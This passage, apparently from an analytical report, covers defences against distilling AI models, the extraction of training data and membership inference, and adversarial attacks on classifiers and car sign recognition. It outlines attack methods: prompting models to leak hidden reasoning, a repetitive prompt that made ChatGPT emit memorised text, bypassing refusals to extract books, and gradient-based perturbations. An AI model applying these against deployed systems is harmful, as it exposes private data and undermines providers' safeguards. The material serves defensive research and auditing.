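Copiers can hide many of these links. According to *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, they automatically remove identifying details from their requests and manage their quotas systematically. Links can also mislead, because a university may put thousands of students behind one network address, and a transfer station mixes copiers with people who only want access. A shared address therefore justifies testing a group's traffic, but not banning everyone in it.

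### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 3,500 of which belong to copiers, and a detector that catches 90% of those. It will correctly flag 3,150 accounts. The number of honest customers it flags depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,825 | 6% |
| 1% | 9,965 | 24% |
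| 0.3% | 2,990 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 76% |

If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, three out of four of its alarms would still be false. At the 0.3% rate that Liu, Guo and Dong measured, about half would be false. If the test ran every day and its errors were independent from day to day, a 0.3% rate would flag about 86,000 honest accounts at least once in a month.

A second signal greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a payment check flags 80% of copiers and 2% of honest customers. Checking only the accounts already flagged at the 1% rate leaves 2,520 copiers and 199 honest customers, so 93% of the remaining alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two signals make errors independently, which may not be true. For example, an honest customer who uses a reseller may have both an odd payment record and odd traffic.

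A model's owner can use weak evidence of copying to decide which accounts a person should review, but needs much stronger evidence to close an account or tamper with the answers it receives.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest way to make answers less useful to a copier is to leave out the reasoning trace. 许 (Xu) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained copies on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference is substantial, but the copy trained on summaries was still very capable. Without that model's score before training, nobody can tell how much of its ability came from the summaries.

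Hidden reasoning needs its own protection because copiers try to make the model repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who did this by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw affecting OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

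Anthropic has three layers of protection. Newer accounts can't edit the record of a conversation on its latest large models, which removes one way of extracting the reasoning. Classifiers block requests meant to extract it in another form. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%, based on early evidence.

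Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting the reasoning tokens that copiers extracted, so that figure leaves out ordinary answers. It also leaves out any copying that Anthropic hasn't noticed. If the drop applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and a few thousand are enough to copy a narrow skill.

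These defenses also burden honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that relied on editing the conversation. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1%, but on a service with 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would block 100,000 legitimate ones. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), customers may have to pay for these blocked requests even though they get no answer. Anthropic also gives up revenue, because copiers were paying for trillions of tokens.

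### Making the answers worse to learn from

A provider can go further and change the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) does this one word at a time. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student and estimates how much training on each possible next word would harm it. The model then chooses its next word w with probability

p′(w) ∝ p(w)^(1/τ) · exp(λ · h(w))

where p(w) is the model's usual probability, h(w) is the estimated harm, λ sets the strength of the defence, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the choice is between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and λ·h is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, so the model now slightly prefers the word it considered worse. Honest users get that word too.

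DOGe (defensive output generation) retrains the model's last layer to try to keep its answers useful to people but misleading to a student model trained on them. Trace rewriting has a language model rewrite each complete answer before the customer sees it, so each answer requires generating a second text.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested all three against three of their six copiers, this time with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the target and its 7-billion-parameter version as the student. These are the copies' average accuracies:

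| Copier | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only one of the nine combinations, ADS against QEDKS, made a difference of more than about one point. In two cases the copy did better with the defence than without it. The researchers report no repeated runs, and their two figures for an undefended SeqKD copy of Llama, 61.1% and 58.3%, differ by 2.8 points, which is more than the defence changed the score in eight of the nine combinations. Most of these effects could therefore be due to chance. The benchmark also didn't measure what honest users lose, so it can't show whether even the 3.5-point effect was worth that loss.

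The three US agencies recommend a narrower version, in which the provider subtly alters answers only for suspected copiers. This protects most customers, but it makes false alarms much more harmful, because a wrongly suspected customer could complain about a closed account but may never find out that they are receiving worse code. The agencies also report that the copiers check the quality of their data for signs of such countermeasures.

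### Giving different accounts the same luck

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, avoid lowering the quality of any answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one question can get many different answers. Their method, LADS, changes only where the randomness comes from:

1. The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning.
2. It counts how many questions each account has asked in each group.
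3. It derives the random numbers for an answer from the group and the count.

An account never gets the same random numbers twice within a group of questions, so its answers vary as usual. But the first question account A asks about triangles, for example, gets the same random numbers as account B's first question about triangles. If the two questions are identical, the answers are too. A copier with many accounts therefore collects near-duplicates.

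The loss arises because the gap between a student model's performance in training and on new questions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent examples. If 50 accounts collect 20,000 answers each and, in the extreme case, all get the same 20,000, the million answers contain only 20,000 independent examples. The bound on the gap is then √50, or about seven, times as large as it would be if all million answers were independent.

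When a Llama student copied Qwen3.5, its GSM8K score rose from 43.6% to 73.4% with ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% with LADS. Across five combinations of student and test, LADS removed between 19% and 44% of what the copier would have gained. This effect is much larger than that of the previous three defences, but the test strongly favoured LADS, because Diao and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings and LADS exploits such near-repetition. A copier with varied questions would trigger many more groups and lose less, as would one who sent all similar questions through the same account. Sorting errors also weaken the defence. In a test on image generators, the standard measure of error rose from 8.5 to 29.8 under full LADS, but only to 9.2 when the sorting was 70% reliable and 70% of the randomness was shared.

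Someone with a single account loses almost nothing. Researchers who send similar prompts from many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving these researchers separate access.

### Sending copiers after useless facts

Dai and Dong use their collection of true but useless topics as a honeypot, a trap that wastes an intruder's effort. Their system scores each session for signs of copying, such as long questions, requests for definitions and sustained use. Once the score passes a threshold, each answer includes an extra sentence that mentions one of the useless topics. Copiers who take their next question from the last answer then ask about that topic, and each useless topic points to three more.

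With 500 queries, this lowered the copy's average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the trap. However, the 95th-percentile score for simulated heavy users was 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6, so a few demanding professionals could trigger the trap and get answers about medieval medicine.

The trap doesn't suit the campaigns of 2026. In one medical test, splitting 500 queries over 20 sessions cut the copier's loss of agreement from 8.2 points to 1.1. The known campaigns used thousands of accounts. Copiers who bring their own list of questions also lose almost nothing. The trap better suits a small specialist service whose likely copier explores a subject step by step.

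### Marking the answers

An owner who can't stop copying may still want to prove it. A provenance signal is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that passes into any student model trained on them. One common design uses a secret key and the last few words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, afresh at every step, and makes the model choose favoured words slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias, which the owner can test for by counting favoured words in the student's output.

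Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. In n words of text from an innocent model, about n/4 will be favoured by chance. If the count is g, the test statistic is

z = (g − 0.25n) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × n)

In 10,000 words, the expected count by chance is 2,500. A count of 2,650 gives z = 3.46, which an innocent model would reach about once in 3,700 tests. That may be convincing when the owner tests only one suspect, but an owner who tests 4,000 models should expect about one innocent model to reach that count.

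Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried a mark of this type, called Radioactivity, and two others. GINSEW makes word probabilities rise and fall in a secret wave, and antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP) steers word choice during generation using a secret key. The marks barely changed the copies' accuracy, and none of them gave usable proof:

- ADFP left no detectable signal in the SeqKD and SODA copies, and practically none in the QEDKS copy.
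- GINSEW's signal was about 10⁻²⁰ times the noise, with or without the mark. The researchers see the clearest separation in the QEDKS copy, but both of its values are effectively zero.
- Radioactivity found nothing significant in the marked SeqKD and SODA copies. In the marked QEDKS copy it found overwhelming evidence, with odds of about 1 in 39 million against chance. It found almost exactly the same evidence in a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers.

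The last result is the most worrying, because an owner who tested only the marked copy would have thought the method worked perfectly. Repeated phrasing is one possible cause. The formula counts every word as new evidence, so if a model keeps reusing a phrase, it can count one coincidence hundreds of times.

The marks may work better against a real copying campaign. A thousand answers give a model very little from which to learn a faint pattern, and the accused companies allegedly collected millions. According to Diao and colleagues, earlier work on Radioactivity detected the mark even when only a small fraction of the training text carried it. Owners should test a mark at the scale of copying they expect.

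### What paraphrasing costs the copier

A copier who suspects a mark can rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried rewriting answers with a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and with machine translation into French and back. They used the SeqKD copier, which had an accuracy of 58.3% and a fidelity of 0.374 without marks or rewriting.

| Mark | Accuracy as received | Paraphrased | Translated and back | Fidelity as received | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
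|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.3% | 56.7% | 48.9% | 0.325 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.3% | 56.2% | 51.1% | 0.376 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1% | 56.1% | 48.6% | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.088 |

Paraphrasing lowered the copier's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and translation lowered it by 5.2 to 11.4. Both removed more than half of the fidelity, as expected when the wording changes. Rewriting also weakened the Radioactivity signal, but that signal had not been significant before rewriting, so it would not have been reliable evidence of copying anyway.

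Rewriting probably does less damage now than these figures suggest. DIPPER dates from 2023, and translating a maths solution twice can easily damage it. A copier could use a good recent language model to rewrite each answer and check that the result was still correct.

### Testing for family resemblance without a mark

An owner who didn't mark its answers can still compare a suspect's behaviour with its own model's. DuFFin, the lineage test in the benchmark, asks both models the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often they agree. Using 508 questions, it gave these scores:

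| Model | Copy of the target? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 0.547 |
| QEDKS | Yes | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.278 |
| SODA | Yes | 0.254 |
| SeqKD | Yes | 0.252 |

A useful test would score the three copies above the four non-copies. Instead, the non-copy scored higher in ten of the twelve pairs of a copy and a non-copy, which is worse than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because three of the non-copies come from the target's own developer and may share its training data. But Mistral comes from a different company, and it still outscored two of the copies. Two good models agree on many questions because both answer them correctly.

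False claims can also be deliberate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite research on owners who fabricate evidence against an independent model and on outsiders who learn to imitate someone else's mark. Even a genuine mark shows only that marked text reached the suspect's training data. People publish chatbot answers online, and a developer may have collected them there without opening an account.

An owner who may need this evidence in court should therefore take precautions before looking at any suspect:

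1. Deposit the secret key, the test and the threshold with a third party, so that nobody can say they were chosen to fit the result.
2. Train one copy on marked answers and one on unmarked answers, and confirm that the test flags only the first.
3. Run the test on several independent models, including some that are as good as the suspect.
4. Record every model tested, and use a stricter threshold if there are many.

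Account records remain better evidence than anything in the suspect model. They can show who asked for the answers, which a hidden pattern can't.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The main limitation is scale. Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges are 151,000 times the benchmark's usual budget, and the students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmark also tested the defences that alter or mark answers against at most three of the six copiers, and the query detectors against only two. The results show that a defence can fail against an ordinary copier, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but they are too limited to rank the defences for a large provider.

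The copiers also didn't adapt to the defences, except by rewriting marked answers. Allouah and colleagues' *The Distillation Game* treats copying as a contest in which each side responds to the other. The provider chooses how to answer, and the copier then adjusts its training. Copiers gained nothing by giving more weight to the most useful answers from an ordinary teacher, but doing so is a natural response to a defence that spoils some answers more than others.

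In general form, the provider's problem is

min over D of [ max over A of score(A, D) ], with the harm to honest users kept below a fixed limit

where D is a defence, A is a training method, and the score is the copy's accuracy. In other words, the provider should judge each defence by the copier who copes with it best. The earlier table of nine combinations can be read this way. QEDKS is the best choice for the copier in every column, scoring 63.3% without a defence, 59.8% against ADS, 63.8% against DOGe and 62.6% against trace rewriting. ADS is therefore the provider's best choice, and it is worth 3.5 points. On the other hand, QEDKS is also the copier that MMD catches every time. A provider that uses both would push it towards SeqKD or SODA, whose copies score about 57% to 58% against ADS. A combination of defences can thus be worth more than either one alone, even if the copier knows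 about both.

### Which defences to combine

A large provider should start by hiding its model's reasoning and linking related accounts, then run MMD on the combined traffic of linked accounts. It should tamper with answers only when two independent signals point to the same group. LADS is worth a trial because it doesn't affect most users. A mark is worth adding only if it passes the test with marked and unmarked copies. DuFFin isn't reliable enough to support an accusation.

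The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of success, because it falls both when copiers give up and when they find a way around the defence. The provider can learn more by regularly copying its own model through ordinary customer accounts, using the best methods available, and checking for these signs of failure:

| Defence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| MMD on linked accounts | The provider's own test campaign raises no alarm, or evidence from another company exposes accounts that passed |
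| Account limits and bans | Total traffic of a suspicious kind recovers within days of a ban, spread over new accounts |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Hidden text appears in visible answers, or a copy trained on summaries does about as well as one trained on full traces |
| Altered answers | The best copying method gains as much from them as from normal answers, or reviewers find many honest customers among those who received them |
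| LADS | Copies trained on answers from 50 accounts are as good as they were without it |
| Provenance mark | The test flags a copy trained on unmarked answers, or misses one trained on marked answers after paraphrasing |

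## Measuring how much training data a model gives away

A model's answers can also expose the data its developer trained it on, which may include private emails, patient records or copyrighted books. Three attacks aim at that data, and success means something different in each:

- Model inversion reconstructs what a typical or particular input looked like. It succeeds if the reconstruction resembles the original.
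- Membership inference tests whether the developer used a record that the attacker already has. It succeeds if the attacker can identify training records with few false alarms.
- Training-data extraction recovers the record itself. It succeeds if the output matches training text too closely, and for too long, to be a coincidence.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published the best-known inversion attack in 2015, against face recognition. The attacker starts with a person's name and a blank image, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence score for that name. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, describe the typical result as a fuzzy image of the person. They consider extraction more dangerous because it can return an exact password or social security number.

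### Why models memorize

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and its loss on a document is lowest when it can reproduce the whole text. For ordinary prose, it achieves most of the reduction in loss by learning grammar and facts that apply to many documents. An account number has no such pattern, so the model can lower its loss only by memorizing the number. Each repetition in the training data gives the model another chance to memorize it, and a larger model has more capacity to store it.

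Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues measured both effects on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using web links that appeared many times on one page in its training data. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of these, and the smallest reproduced none. Removing duplicate pages would not have prevented this, because all the copies were on the same page.

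### Testing whether a record was used

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who can show that the clinic used a particular person's record learns that the person has HIV.

Early attacks guessed that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it fell below a fixed threshold. This confuses training records with easy ones, since a model finds a nursery rhyme easy to predict whether or not it saw that particular copy. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, adjusts for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many stand-ins for the target, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The test is then

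Λ = p(target's score | record used) / p(target's score | record not used)

Suppose the stand-ins score 4 on average with the record and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target scores 4.5, the two densities are 0.352 and 0.018, so Λ is about 20. This is strong evidence, but if the developer used only one in 100 of the records under suspicion, the chance that it used this one is still 17%. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) cites the theorem behind the method, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to the lemma, no other test identifies more members at the same false positive rate, provided both density curves are accurate.

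Carlini, Chien and colleagues also argued for judging these attacks by the share of members they identify at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, because an attack with good average accuracy may not identify any individual member with confidence. In the example, a threshold of 5.09 meets that limit and identifies 14% of members.

Critics reply that membership tests on large language models often do little better than chance. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers train bigger models on more data with fewer passes over it, so each record leaves a weaker trace. But many of the tests that did poorly skipped the stand-ins, which take a lot of compute to train. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the full LiRA attack on models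 with up to a billion parameters. It worked, though in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. With bell curves like those above, an AUC of 0.7 would mean catching about 1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

So the critics are mostly right that membership tests work poorly on single records in huge training sets. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes the tests as markedly more effective against a model that a hospital or bank has fine-tuned on its own files. An attacker can also test whether a whole dataset was used in training by combining the weak signals from its many records.

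### Recovering the text itself

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 by generating a large amount of text with it and selecting 1,800 passages that looked memorized. Most of their selection methods looked for text to which GPT-2 gave a surprisingly high probability compared with a smaller model or a file-compression program. OpenAI checked the passages against the training data and confirmed 604, of which 16 contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 had memorized these passages even though its loss was, on average, only about 10% lower on training data than on new text, a gap so small that many people had assumed the model could not memorize much.

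Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a repetitive request that pushed ChatGPT out of its chat style and raised the share of its output copied from training data about 150-fold. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more, so training the model to behave as a chatbot had seemed to solve the problem. For $200, they recovered over 10,000 passages, which they verified against nine terabytes of web text. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained real personal information that the model had memorized. The attack was specific to that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

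Whole books came next. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and kept asking. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to bypass refusals first |
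|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so we can infer little from its result about how much more of the book its weights contain. The researchers chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorized, and even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first step. Newer models have replaced all four.

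In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning, a service that providers sell openly. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. When given summaries of other books, the models reproduced passages verbatim, some over 460 words long. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce passages from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well in a test on one book, but fine-tuning on synthetic stories had little effect.

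Their headline claim, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts any match of five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and pools matches over 100 attempts per excerpt. The summaries were also half as long as the excerpts and may have given away some of the wording. Cooper, who co-wrote the Harry Potter study, accepts the long passages as genuine. The disputed paper's breakdown supports the objection. Models fine-tuned on a different author covered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of that was in passages of more than 50 words, which comes to under 3% of the book. Exceptions include *Coraline*, where GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% in passages of that length.

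### Separating memory from good guessing

A capable model will sometimes complete a sentence correctly without having seen it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after that data's cutoff. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was probably prediction. For 50-token completions, the model was correct on 0.74% of the training passages, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

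They also distinguish what a model has memorized from what an attacker could realistically extract. Measured against a newer book by the same author, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% word for word. Some of the other memorized text would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

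Ordinary users can trigger leaks too. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that three open models reproduced far less training text when prompted with everyday sentences than with the openings of real training documents. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much as under attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

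### Putting a price on extraction

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, April 2026) proposed measuring the risk of extraction by the number of queries an attacker needs. An API is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to recover any protected passage of l tokens.

To estimate b, the owner runs the protected text through the model and notes the rank rₜ of each correct token among the model's predictions. A token ranked third can never have a probability above 1/3, however the attacker adjusts the temperature, because two others are at least as likely. The chance of getting the whole passage in one try is therefore at most

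p ≤ (1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/rₗ)

and b = −log₂ p for the easiest passage. If a five-token passage has ranks of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, then p is at most 1/8 and b is 3, so the attacker needs at least eight queries on average. If every rank is 1, b is 0 and a single query is enough. The calculation assumes that the best prompt is the text that comes before the passage. No other prompt did better in the researchers' tests, but that doesn't rule one out.

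Liu, Evans and Xiong also prove that passing a membership test doesn't guarantee safety from extraction. Membership tests measure how much a record changed the model's behaviour, whereas extraction depends only on how likely the model is to output the text. If a model would complete a famous sentence 40% of the time anyway, training on it once more may change almost nothing, but the model can still output the sentence. Someone trying to prove in court that a developer used a book needs the comparison with unseen text, but an owner who wants to keep a model from outputting certain text should count how many queries it takes to extract it.

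### Running an audit

A developer can measure leakage directly by planting strings that it would recognize:

1. Generate random strings in the format of the data that needs protecting, such as fake patient numbers. Plant some of them once, some 10 times and some 100 times, and hold back 999 others.
2. Train the model as planned.
3. Give the model the words that came before each planted string, and calculate the probability that it continues with the string. Do the same for the held-back strings.
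4. For each planted string, count the held-back strings that score at least as high, add one, and divide by 1,000. If the result is 0.001, the model has almost certainly memorized the string.
5. Convert the probability p into a number of queries. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3,000 queries if p is one in a thousand.
6. Try to recover the strings through the finished product, with its filters on.

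The fourth step is the test that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use, and random strings suit it well because the developer knows for certain which ones were left out of training. But planted strings are artificial, so the audit should include real records too. Liu, Evans and Xiong found that repetitive boilerplate and highly unusual passages are especially easy to extract. A developer can get an early warning with little compute by comparing the model's loss on new data with its loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of these losses is closely related to LiRA's success. But a good ratio isn't enough to clear a model, as GPT-2 shows.

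### Choosing a defence

If the model reproduces only the strings planted many times, the first remedy is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. It requires little beyond computing time, but it has to find repeats within documents as well as between them. The evidence for it is mixed. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, two Pythia models trained on deduplicated data reproduced slightly more training text than the ordinary versions (0.596% of output against 0.548% for the larger pair). Liu, Evans and Xiong warn that removing near-duplicates can make the remaining text more distinctive and so easier to extract, though they infer this from which passages leaked most.

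If strings planted once come back, the developer should remove the sensitive data or use differential privacy. This is a guarantee that no single record changes the trained model much. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The usual method limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient number from a model that never saw it. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training on the record raises that to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 1 in 335, which is much less comforting.

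Differential privacy slows training and makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, which may matter most in medicine. The guarantee also weakens if the same details appear in several records. When Liu, Evans and Xiong fine-tuned GPT-2 on company emails, differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε further did not cut the risk by orders of magnitude.

Output filters compare each answer with the protected text and block matches. They need no retraining, but they add a check to every answer, block some legitimate quotations, and can miss slightly altered copies. They also offer no protection once an attacker has the weights.

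Providers can also train a model not to recite its training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, Liu, Evans and Xiong estimated that an attacker with about four billion queries could extract 20% of the book passages they tested. Instruction training, plus further training against verbatim copying, cut this to 0.4%, and limits on the API cut it to 0.03%. However, such training may only hide the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of a much larger Llama model recited very little, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's work brought most of the memorized text back. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model should therefore repeat the audit on a fine-tuned copy.

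### What an intelligence service could gain

Researchers carried out all the recoveries described above. These show that a foreign intelligence service with the same access could have obtained private people's phone numbers and addresses from GPT-2 or ChatGPT, but not that any service did.

We can only guess what an intelligence service could extract from a model trained on confidential records, but the experiments offer some clues. The service would often already know part of what it wanted, such as an officer's name or the standard opening of a hospital letter, and could prompt the model to continue from there. Details that recur across many documents would be the easiest to recover. These might be unit names and locations in military reports, or the addresses and contacts of frequent customers in customer records. A model trained on medical records could reveal a condition that someone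 would pay to keep secret, and a membership test might be enough to expose it.

A model may also give away users' prompts if it was trained on them. For example, a user allegedly sent Russian government passwords to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek trained a model on those passwords, an outsider might be able to recover them from the model, but nobody has reported doing so.

A service would also have to check whatever it extracted. Nasr and colleagues could not confirm any personal information in about 14% of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain it, and GPT-2 once named an unrelated person as the killer in a real murder. A service that can break into the developer's network would do better to steal the records, which are complete and don't need guesswork.

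## Checking whether outsiders can change what an AI application decides or says

Some attackers want to change a model's answers rather than copy the model or its training data. To attack a classifier, they look for a small change to the input that changes the output. If the target is an application built on a language model, they write text that the model will read while it is running or learn from during training.

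### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear score, in which each input xᵢ has a weight wᵢ:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To push the score up as far as possible, they raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible shift is

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

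A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale picture has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the score can shift by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. That could raise it from −2.5 to 2.5, and the probability from 8% to 92%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no pixel has changed by more than 13 of its 256 shades.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift is 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and still be easy to fool.

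Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large ε of 0.25, but people could still read the digits.

### Searching for the right change

A neural network has no single weight for each input. But an attacker who holds the network's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how fast the error L would grow as each input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used the signs of these slopes in place of the signs of the weights:

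x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This single step made one network misread 89.4% of digits. The gradient changes as the input changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps. After each one, the attacker recalculates the gradient and pulls back any input value that has moved more than ε from its original.

An attacker without the weights can estimate a slope by slightly changing one input value and measuring how the score changes. For 10,000 input values, this takes 10,001 queries per step, so practical attacks change many values at once, which gives a rougher estimate. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can find the boundary between two labels by repeated halving, as in label-only extraction, then search along it for a close match to the input they want to disguise.

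Researchers still disagree about why transfer attacks, which do this search on a surrogate model, also fool the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave much like linear models, and that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the first claim and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, list several rival explanations, including that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. Models trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why an input that fools one often fools another.

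### Testing stickers on real cars

An attack on a physical object has to work from many distances and angles, and through a camera the attacker doesn't control. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, and designed each attack using two surrogate models. They then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park, three times for each set-up.

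Two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign worked every time, both against one car's recognition of stop signs. The other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been visible for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work the whole time. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it hides the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because one success is enough. A fake with only a 10% chance of working at each moment has a 65% chance of being detected at least once.

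Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The tests also took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, and measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked.

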